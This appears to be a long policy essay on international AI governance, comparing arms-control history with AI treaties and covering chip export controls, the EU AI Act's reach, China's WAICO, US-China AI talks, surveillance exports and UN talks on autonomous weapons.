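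Data centres are easier to find, since the largest are huge buildings that need a great deal of electricity. Warships were similarly visible, and states counted them for the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspections. But one data centre may serve banks, laboratories and an army on the same day, and an inspector who could see what it was running might see all their secrets. States might be able to verify a limit on the size of data centres from outside, but a rule about which models they may train would need either intrusive inspection or a technical way to check the work without exposing it.

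*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful than the dead-zone argument. It finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors did fail. On this basis, it expresses "qualified optimism", at least about AI development that needs enormous computing power, provided governments prepare in advance. The two positions are compatible if the optimism applies to chips and data centres and the pessimism to software. An obvious tactic for opponents of a norm is then to insist that any agreement cover uses of AI but not quantities of hardware.

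### Which weapons states have restrained

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient India to the present. They attribute success to restraint being both desirable and feasible. Restraint is desirable when a weapon's horror seems to outweigh its military value. It is feasible when the limit is clear, states are able to keep to it, and they can see whether others do. It also helps if only a few states' agreement is essential.

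Whether states give up a weapon usually depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, but the states that have them keep them because they are so effective, while most states have given up chemical weapons. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, possibly because an untrained commoner could kill a knight with one, but crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the 12th century.

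Simple, complete bans have done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. States in the early twentieth century tried to regulate how submarines attacked merchant ships and which cities aircraft could bomb, and both sets of rules collapsed in wartime. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which is absolute but narrow, has held. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they gave up little by accepting the ban.

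An agreement's legal status seems to have made almost no difference to whether states showed restraint. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War, while the Soviet Union and the United States held back from anti-satellite weapons for years without any agreement. Under the dead-zone argument, the anti-satellite talks count as a failure because they produced no treaty, but Scharre and Lamberth count the same period as a success because both sides held back. Failed negotiations over AI therefore don't prove that a norm has no effect. Scharre and Lamberth also stress the fear of retaliation. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could respond with gas of their own.

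The paper rates the landmine ban "generally successful", but its comparison ends in 2022, before five members left the ban. It does note that Finland and Ukraine had hinted in 2014 that they might withdraw.

They think a general ban on AI is hopeless because it would be much less clear than a ban on poison gas. They compare it to a nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industry. Narrower limits may be possible, but a state could change an autonomous weapon's software as soon as inspectors left. They suggest restricting features of weapons that other states can observe. For example, if governments fear swarms of small armed drones, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are, so that nobody would have to inspect the software.

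### Why the landmine campaign is a poor model for autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, wants a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and found that the campaign had copied them too closely.

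Landmines and blinding lasers are recognisable objects that cause characteristic injuries. Campaigners against landmines showed photographs of people who had lost limbs, and almost anyone can imagine going blind. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to nearly any weapon, in varying degrees. It causes no characteristic injury, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but sounds like science fiction, which helps opponents argue that regulation is premature. Yet Rosert and Sauer note that at least one weapon already in service, the Harpy, selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

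The campaign's main legal argument was that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer think this is risky, because better technology could prove it wrong. They prefer the ethical argument that letting a machine decide who lives and dies violates human dignity, which would still apply to a perfectly accurate weapon. They also want a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, instead of a ban on a category of weapons that nobody can define.

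Their first recommendation seems sound, though arguments about dignity may not persuade a government that expects machines to kill fewer civilians. Scharre and Lamberth's history counts against the second, because a duty of human control, like the failed submarine rules, allows a weapon in some circumstances and forbids it in others. It is also hard to verify, since an observer who sees a missile strike can't tell whether anyone considered the target, or how carefully. The landmine treaty suggests a compromise. Its drafters announced an absolute ban and put the complicated exceptions into the definition of a mine. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly ban a few recognisable types outright and require human control over the rest.

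### What the nuclear analogy can and cannot teach

Nuclear technology is the most popular comparison for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and people fear catastrophe from both. But AI is largely software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz argues the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what not to do.

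Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, countries would have given an international body control of nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, after the two superpowers had become able to destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. An AI proposal that would freeze the current ranking of countries would probably be rejected too, even by governments that share its supporters' concern about safety.

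The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other members to forgo nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. Scharre and Lamberth consider it a great success because only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, whereas many people had predicted 25 to 30. Non-nuclear members also accept inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they recognised that inspections would reassure Moscow that Germany was not building a bomb. They could accept the risk because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's army or economy. A government that opened its AI systems to inspectors could not be sure of revealing so little.

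Many proposals treat advanced chips as AI's equivalent of uranium. Sastry and colleagues think the case for controlling a scarce input applies to chips too, but they point out that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation. Nuclear history also has no direct equivalent of releasing a trained model's weights. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, but someone who has the weights can skip training, the most expensive stage of production.

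### The first lever: scarce inputs

Advanced AI depends on raw material that supplier countries can withhold from an autocrat. This gives those countries a form of leverage that democracy promoters never had, because democracy has no such material.

Japan's rulers restricted guns by controlling the people who made them. In 1607 they ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, and two years later they began paying them salaries whether or not they made any guns. Production fell to a few hundred a year, and Japan had few firearms for about 250 years. Scharre and Lamberth count this among the most successful weapons restrictions in history. But Japan controlled only its own gunsmiths. When American warships arrived in 1853, their guns fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal cannons, more than two centuries old, fired shot of six to eight pounds.

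There is modern evidence that controlling supplies can limit a rival's access to technology. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips for 5G networks. A factory in Taiwan made the chips, but it relied on American manufacturing equipment, whose use the United States restricted. Suppliers also have an advantage in computing power, since most of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers is in the United States.

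The small gap that Abiri found between American and Chinese models suggests that a country can come close to the leaders with much less computing power. Scharre and Lamberth warn that developers may need less of it over time as their methods become more efficient, and that export controls can lead the target to build its own industry faster. A supplier that restricts chips too tightly may therefore lose its influence. Withholding chips also doesn't establish a norm by itself. If the supplier wants to stay ahead, the target has no reason to think that better conduct would end the restrictions. Restrictions support a norm only if countries that accept it can get the chips, and if suppliers don't make commercial or strategic exceptions for countries that don't accept it.

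### The second lever: access to a large market

The other lever is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the EU's ability to set rules for the world. A company that wants European customers may follow European rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Other governments may also copy the rules into their own law. European policymakers hope that the AI Act will become a global benchmark, as the EU's data protection law did.

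The EU's conditions for selling AI in its market resemble its conditions for membership, but they reach companies in countries that could never join, and they don't require those countries' governments to cooperate. They affect only those who want to sell in Europe, which leaves out armies, and police forces that build their own systems. The AI Act also doesn't apply to military uses. Developers can offer Europeans a different version of a model, or release it there later, more easily than a carmaker can run two production lines. The EU has also already postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, after lobbying by companies and others, which gives developers less reason to adapt to them early.

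Governments can do harm by copying other countries' rules. Diya (2024) argues in *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance* that European rules depend on European courts and rights law, which other countries don't adopt when they copy the text. Germany's 2017 law on illegal online content required social media companies to remove such content quickly and to appoint a local representative. The think tank Justitia found in 2019 that the law had served as a template for censorship in 13 countries. Some governments use the requirement for a local representative to threaten a company's staff with prosecution.

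The AI Act has similar provisions. It bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and leaves enforcement to national authorities that must act independently. Diya imagines India adopting the same words. In March 2024, the Indian government advised companies to seek permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models, after Google's chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. An official with the power to ban deceptive AI could decide that such an answer was deceptive. By the usual count, India's adoption of the EU's rule would be a success for the Brussels effect.

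### A hard case: facial recognition by the police

The technology and the regime have been separate targets so far, but they overlap in police facial recognition. Suppose a city's police install cameras and software that matches faces against a watchlist. A technical norm can require the software to be accurate, to work equally well for every ethnic group, and to log each search. These are sensible requirements, but if the watchlist includes opposition organisers, better accuracy helps the police catch more of them.

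Whether the surveillance system is repressive depends on who writes the watchlist, whether a court can remove a name, and whether journalists can report abuses. These are all features of the regime. Outsiders could ask to inspect the list, but it probably includes some genuine suspects, so the police would have a legitimate reason to refuse. A complete ban would be clearer but hard to verify, because a camera looks the same with or without the software.

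Outsiders could instead watch what the police do, for example by recording whom they arrest after a demonstration. That takes local lawyers and NGOs, which foreign-agent laws close down, so resistance to democracy promotion defeats the technology norm as well. Facial recognition also weakens democracy promotion, because people who expect the police to identify them are less likely to protest, and outside supporters of democracy lose the local partners they depend on. Restricting computing power or access to the European market helps little here, since matching faces needs far less computing power than training a frontier model and a police force isn't trying to reach European customers.

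Such uses also occur outside autocracies. Diya describes authoritarianism as a set of values found in liberal societies too, and cites a 2019 survey in which 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance, 32 of them with technology from American companies. Diya also cites COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A 2016 investigation found that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk by the software.

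These examples show that a democratic country of origin doesn't make a system safe for civil liberties, but not that the form of government is unimportant. Reporters could investigate COMPAS and publish what they found, and Diya's own warning about exporting the AI Act relies on the assumption that independent institutions limit abuse. A better approach is to ask, for every police force, who may use the system, against whom, and who can stop them.

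### Which methods of resistance carry over

The tactic of using friendly observers carries over most directly to AI. A developer that chooses its own evaluator, and decides what the evaluator may see and for how long, can get a favourable report as easily as Azerbaijan's government did. Cooley's remedy of published standards for observers would help with AI evaluators too.

Just as a regime can find another patron, a developer can look for another supplier, investor or host country. This may work even better for technology, because a patron can stop paying, while a developer that has downloaded a capable open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, no longer depends on whoever released it. Opponents of shared AI norms can also appeal to rival principles, adding innovation to sovereignty and security. They can weaken a testing agency from within, as they can an election-monitoring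 office, because both need a budget and staff.

Cutting off local partners, a tactic regimes use to resist outside influence, only partly works for AI. It weakens norms that depend on people inside the target, such as employees who report a skipped test or researchers who need access to a model. It does not protect against limits on chips, because a supplier can impose them without help from anyone in the receiving country. Governments also have pacts to hand over each other's dissidents, which have no obvious counterpart among developers.

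AI developers can also get around rules in ways that rulers never could. A developer can change a system minutes after an evaluator approves it, or move a copy to another country overnight. If a rule applies only above a certain amount of computing power, a developer with better training methods may be able to build an equally dangerous model just below that limit, without breaking the rule or arguing against it.

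## Rival principles, rival institutions and exports in civilian AI

A government that dislikes an AI norm usually has to work more slowly than a developer, which can avoid a rule by building a model just below its threshold. The government can endorse the norm but interpret it differently, found an institution where its interpretation prevails, or sell other governments equipment that makes it cheap to do what the norm discourages. China is the usual example of all three, but the United States and the EU also choose their wording, partners and customers to serve their own interests.

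### What "safe", "sovereignty" and "human-centred" mean

Those who endorse the same AI principles often disagree about what they mean. Natorski cites a 2019 survey of ethics guidelines that identified five core principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but found substantial differences in how they were interpreted and applied.

The word "safe" is one example. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised laws and standards to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Chinese rules cover both. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, counts China's 2023 measures on generative AI among the rules that reduce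 the technology's risks. Those measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A chatbot that accurately described the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would probably be unsafe in this sense, even if its developer had tested it thoroughly.

The EU's AI Act aims to protect "health, safety, fundamental rights", so a system that works perfectly can still be illegal. For example, the Act bans companies from building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. It also bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The argument for putting rights into product law is that the people a system watches or scores rarely buy it, so its maker has little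 commercial reason to protect them. The exceptions are a weakness because they leave the cameras in place for a later government that might want to use them more widely.

American usage has changed the most. According to Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), Vice President JD Vance made it clear at the Paris summit in February 2025 that winning the AI race came first and that safety concerns were a hindrance. The administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute later that year. In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, it said it wanted to ensure that free speech "flourishes in the era of AI", and by that standard much of what China calls safety is censorship. But in November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected to exchange methods with China for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New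 AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The administration again accepted testing, at least as a way for the two rivals to manage risk.

China, the European Union and the United States also mean different things when they defend their sovereignty. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 tells suppliers of AI to "respect other countries' national sovereignty", and opposes using AI to interfere in their "social systems and social order". A government could use that wording to object to foreign criticism of its surveillance. The European Commission uses the term technological sovereignty to mean relying less on foreign chips, cloud services and models. American officials are mostly concerned about outside regulation. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according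 to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

All sides have endorsed "human-centred" AI, but they mean different things by it. The Group of 20, which includes China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the EU, endorsed human-centred AI principles in 2019, based on the OECD's. The EU's AI Act promotes "human-centric" AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other countries founded in July 2026, has committed itself to a "people-centered approach", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The European term refers to individuals with rights they can enforce against the state. In Chinese official language, "the people" are a collective whose interests the Communist Party claims to represent, so AI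 that brings jobs and better public services is people-centred even if nobody can challenge how the police use it.

Iran shows how little a state can commit to by using the term "human-centered." At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official offered to help develop a "human-centered" AI ecosystem and asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The official also condemned American and Israeli use of AI in war. UN investigators had reported in 2025 that Iran used drones and facial recognition to find women not wearing headscarves. Iran's version of the norm therefore restricts its enemies' use of AI, but apparently not its own use at home.

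### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, along with a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance. According to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, the number then rose to 38, and China was the first to ratify it. Russia has accepted the agreement by government decree. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date both the agreement and the decree took effect. That date may apply only to the decree, so WAICO's legal standing at the end of 2026 is uncertain.

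Waico's founders include Russia, Venezuela and Ethiopia, but also Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. The 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's members, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink say norms start to cascade. Joining an organisation is also a weaker commitment than adopting a norm.

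Beijing's case rests on inclusion and development. Xi presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The argument is strong because a hundred states belong to none of the main AI initiatives. But a government's membership does not give its citizens any say, as was the case when Saudi Arabia joined the OECD Recommendation.

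The development offer is useful but small so far. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Even if only the other 37 signatories shared them, each would get about 27 a year. China will also set up centres for applying AI with members of regional groups such as the African Union, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*.

Xi's complaint about export controls may matter more to governments that want advanced chips. At the Shanghai conference he warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times reads as a rebuke to Washington. Zeng and colleagues argue that such controls leave less room for cooperation on safety and have not stopped AI from spreading. China has an interest in this argument because it is the main target of the controls. Still, it has a point that governments cannot easily ask a country to share responsibility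 for a technology they are trying to keep from it.

China Economic Review describes WAICO as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system, which would make it a case of forum shifting. But China says it wants the UN to play the central role, and the UN has been a good forum for China. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to development and national sovereignty. China also co-chairs, with Zambia, a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies that promotes AI training. Basu expected China to use WAICO to form a common position among its members and then take it to the UN. If he is right, WAICO will serve more to prepare for the UN than to replace it, and evidence of this would be members voting together at the UN on texts they drafted in Shanghai.

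UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO. China has almost nothing to lose by asking. If the United States accepts, WAICO will gain a great deal of standing, and if it refuses, China can say that its organisation is open to everyone.

### Why Washington voted against the UN panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine objected to a Russian expert on the panel.

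Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that might be influenced by "authoritarian regimes seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies", AP reported. She complained that the selection of the panel's members had not been transparent.

The panel's makeup and powers give little reason to fear authoritarian control. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for it, and two of its 40 members are Chinese and two are American. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel. It can't make rules, and its co-chairs have declined to recommend policies. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about precedent. If governments come to treat the panel's findings as authoritative, they may later build UN rules on them,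 and authoritarian states have as many votes in the General Assembly as democracies do.

The free speech argument also deserves to be taken seriously, because international rules against harmful AI content could give governments another excuse for censorship. Basu notes that democracies such as India and Indonesia increasingly block content or shut down the internet too. But the Trump administration weakened its own case at the start of 2026 by withdrawing from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. It has also cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy.

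On innovation, the United States argues that the country leading in AI has the most to lose from slow international rules written by countries that don't build it. This is a reason to oppose binding rules, but little reason to oppose a scientific report. It also helps explain why Washington prefers to choose its own partners. Lovelace offered American support to "like-minded nations" that encourage AI in line with shared values.

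The best-known such partnership, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. US officials also promote American products directly. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said at the New Delhi summit, meaning everything from chips to finished models. A partnership like Pax Silica can act faster than the UN and keep rivals out. However, its members have agreed to be reliable suppliers and customers, which is little indication of how they will treat their own citizens.

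The United States still engages with the UN to some extent, and sent a speaker to the Geneva dialogue in July. Guterres had wanted the panel to let all states take part in such discussions "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can require anything of Washington, so it gives up little by taking part.

### Talks between the United States and China

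The American government has been more willing to discuss AI with China alone. The two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The White House said both leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". Unlike the different meanings of "human-centred", this difference seems harmless, since both terms refer to the same talks.

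Bessent described the aims in more detail before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. He said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident, and that they would compare ways of testing models and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Xi has also said that AI should always remain under human control. These are all safety norms, and Bessent did not list surveillance or censorship among the aims. Leaving them out probably makes agreement easier, because both governments fear an AI system that nobody controls but disagree about what a government may do with one it controls.

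Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced friendly words but few details. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but no one has announced what these will contain or when the two sides will negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

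Trump had rejected "globalist regulation" the day before. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules that other countries help write but would accept limits he negotiates with the one rival that can match them. He may also have been improvising. A published text would help show which explanation is right, especially if it placed obligations on American developers.

A deal between these two governments could do more for safety than a declaration with 86 endorsers, because their countries have about 90% of the computing power of the world's largest AI supercomputers. It would also leave out every other country. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the same APEC gathering that the lack of global governance on AI was an "enormous risk". An incident channel works only if each government tells its rival about failures it would prefer to hide, and the channel's existence won't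 show whether they do.

### Countries that accept more than one offer

Many developing countries would rather take what is useful from both China and the United States than side with either. Indonesia and Brazil have joined WAICO. India joined Pax Silica in February, the same month it hosted a summit whose declaration both China and the United States endorsed. Basu writes that developing countries remain open to working with China, the EU and the United States to advance their own digital development, and are wary of ideological quarrels.

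Governments that import AI have practical reasons to depend on more than one supplier. Chinese equipment is often cheaper and easier to install than Western alternatives, but some of it allegedly contains back doors for espionage. American products are still the most advanced in many areas, but the US government can cut off access. In June 2026, according to Financial Express, it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models. A ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi could see this as a reason to keep a second supplier, whatever it thinks of Chinese politics.

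Having two suppliers also gives a government more bargaining power, as having other patrons did for rulers under pressure to democratise. It can point to what China offers when asking the EU for less demanding conditions or the United States for more computing power. This bargaining power declines once the government has built its police databases, cloud services and staff training around one supplier, because switching becomes expensive.

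This freedom to choose can serve good or bad ends. It can help a health ministry buy a cheap diagnostic model without being lectured, or a police ministry find a supplier that won't ask about its surveillance. Basu hopes that developing countries will use the UN process to propose their own norms, which would promote development and protect the individual. Not all of these governments want both, and their citizens will often have to press for individual rights.

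### Who buys facial recognition

The best-known evidence on AI exports comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which companies in 36 countries exported AI to 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 deals involving facial recognition, and American companies made 128.

China is a large exporter overall, so its larger total would not be surprising on its own. The economists therefore asked whether a country's political system helps predict what it buys and from whom, using other kinds of trade for comparison.

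| What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|
| Chinese surveillance AI: autocracies and weak democracies against other countries | Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import it |
| American AI: the same two groups | No such difference |
| Other advanced Chinese technologies: the same two groups | No such difference |
| Chinese surveillance AI: years with domestic unrest against other years | Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import it in years with unrest |

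The second comparison makes it unlikely that autocracies just want more AI in general, and the third makes it unlikely that they just prefer to trade with China. The timing of the purchases suggests why buyers want the cameras. Imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of buyers' political institutions.

That last finding does not prove that the cameras caused the decline. A frightened government may arrest opponents, close newspapers and buy cameras in the same year, and it might have made the arrests and closed the newspapers even without the cameras. Counting deals also gives a pilot project in one railway station the same weight as a system for a whole capital, and misses any sale that nobody made public. The data end in 2021, before the boom in generative AI.

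There is better evidence that the technology does what such a buyer hopes. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same economists found that local authorities in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But China has a large police force and courts that answer to the ruling party, so the same cameras might achieve less in a country where the police are disorganised or a judge can order them to stop.

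The United States also exports surveillance AI. The 2019 survey that Diya cites, by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, found Chinese surveillance AI in 63 countries, about twice the number with American systems. It also found that 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Buying surveillance technology is therefore poor evidence of a government's values. The figures do not mean that democracies are more repressive, because rich countries can afford more cameras and the survey did not distinguish lawful from abusive use.

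The EU's rules on AI are weaker for exports than for its own market. The AI Act controls what companies sell and use in the EU, but it does not stop European companies from exporting systems that it bans there. Human-rights groups such as Amnesty International criticised this gap when the EU adopted the law. The gap lets other governments say that the EU calls these rights universal but does not protect them when its companies sell abroad.

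### Do buyers adopt the seller's norms?

A government that buys Chinese cameras might become more repressive because it has adopted the seller's way of thinking. Or it might have wanted to watch its critics all along and bought the cameras because the price was good. Better arguments or a rival training programme could help protect the norm in the first case, but probably not in the second.

Most of the evidence so far favours the second explanation. Beraja and colleagues found that purchases follow unrest, which suggests that demand comes from the buyer. Basu attributes the similar spread of internet controls primarily to domestic politics, not to blind copying of China. He also thinks a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy makes it unlikely that developing countries will fully adopt a state-controlled vision. Many of them see value in both human-rights safeguards and public order.

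Some AI products may spread a norm that the buyer never chose. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might automatically censor material about the right to protest, wherever people use it. A school system that adopts the model for its low price could then limit what pupils read without any official deciding to. American models have defaults too, and Washington assumes that spreading its "stack" will bring influence. Basu's warning is easier to test than most claims about Chinese influence, because researchers can ask the same model the same political questions in several countries and languages, and see whether its answers change when a local company modifies it.

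The effect of training is harder to judge, because an official who attends a seminar in Shanghai may or may not come home with a new view of what governments should control. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without explicitly endorsing Beijing's AI diplomacy or its proposed institutions. Two months later, more than two dozen of them signed the WAICO agreement. His point about institutions is therefore out of date, but a government can still join for training places and computing power without accepting China's view of speech or privacy.

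### How much influence China has over standards

Those who claim that China is replacing existing norms often cite its activity in technical standards bodies. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). ITU standards matter because developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy when they lack the resources to write their own. A surveillance standard can also favour particular uses, for example by specifying which personal details a camera system should be able to store. The US AI Action Plan complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape such standards.

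But a proposal may never become a standard, and ITU standards are voluntary unless a government adopts them. Prominent Chinese proposals have also failed there. From 2019 the telecoms company Huawei and its Chinese partners promoted New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols that critics said would give states more control over their networks. Western governments and internet engineers opposed it, and the ITU never adopted it.

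The main international committee on AI standards belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its secretariat is American, although its first chairman worked for Huawei. A Chinese company can do well in such a committee because it sends good engineers, in which case its success is little evidence that Beijing's political preferences have prevailed. Counting proposals or chairmanships therefore exaggerates China's influence over norms. A better measure would be how many Chinese proposals survive in the final text, and whether those make surveillance easier or safeguards harder to require.

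On current evidence, China is adding to the existing norms more than it is replacing them. Its initiatives use much of the same vocabulary, WAICO's members still take part in the UN process, and its best-known attempt to rewrite a major technical standard failed. China's opportunity comes largely from the American retreat. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and, a few months later, a Chinese resolution on AI and development that the United States supported. By 2026 the United States was voting against a panel of scientists, leaving the countries that had voted for the panel to debate what "safe" and "trustworthy" should mean.

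## Blocked and diluted rules on military AI

The United States could not stop the UN's scientific panel by voting against it, because the General Assembly decides by majority, but the UN talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus, so a single objection can stop them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that because an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Opponents of binding rules have used arguments, procedure and their own conduct to resist them, and after twelve years of talks there is still no treaty on these weapons.

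### Why the talks have stayed in one forum

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties hold a review conference every five years. Any one party can block a new protocol, a mandate to negotiate one, or even a meeting's agenda.

Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, and the parties sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the Swiss delegation regretted that some countries had misused the consensus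 rule. In 2023 the parties asked the group, which met formally for ten days a year, to draft "elements of an instrument" within three years, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

Opponents of a treaty have a reason to keep the talks in the CCW, where they have a veto. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Many supporters of a treaty also want to stay, because they hope to bind the states that make these weapons, and those states are in the CCW. South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate and, in the same speech, warned against moving the talks.

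India made a fuller case for this forum. Its ambassador said that the CCW brings the major military powers together with a wider membership, that states "inhabit different security realities", and that parallel sets of rules would fragment the law. India also wants to protect legitimate research and peaceful uses, and to avoid stigmatising new technology. The membership point is a good one, because a treaty without the main producers would restrain few of these weapons. But India asked for enough time to keep deliberating and gave no end date. Consensus also gives India a veto, which must appeal to a country with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

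### What the experts agreed and what they cut

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a set of elements by consensus. The elements define lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) applies to them, and call for human judgment and control. They also include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

They cut a lot from the text to get this agreement. Brazil complained that the final version had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier draft had contained, and that its prohibitions were weaker. Mexico wanted firmer provisions against bias, and Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria said that "a few delegations" had introduced some of the fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name those delegations.

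The consensus rule therefore lets an opponent influence every paragraph as well as the final decision. A state that removes the provisions it dislikes and then accepts the rest can also take credit for being flexible. Supporters accept such bargains because the alternative may be no text. Germany, which had wanted more, called the report an excellent result given how many ways the process could have failed.

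### The arguments against new rules

For years, opponents of a treaty could object that nobody had defined what it would cover. The objection was serious because autonomy comes in degrees and armies already rely on partly autonomous systems to shoot down incoming missiles. A loose definition could outlaw defences that save lives, and advances in technology could soon make a precise one out of date. The United States said in September that states had long lacked a definition partly because the technology was advancing so rapidly.

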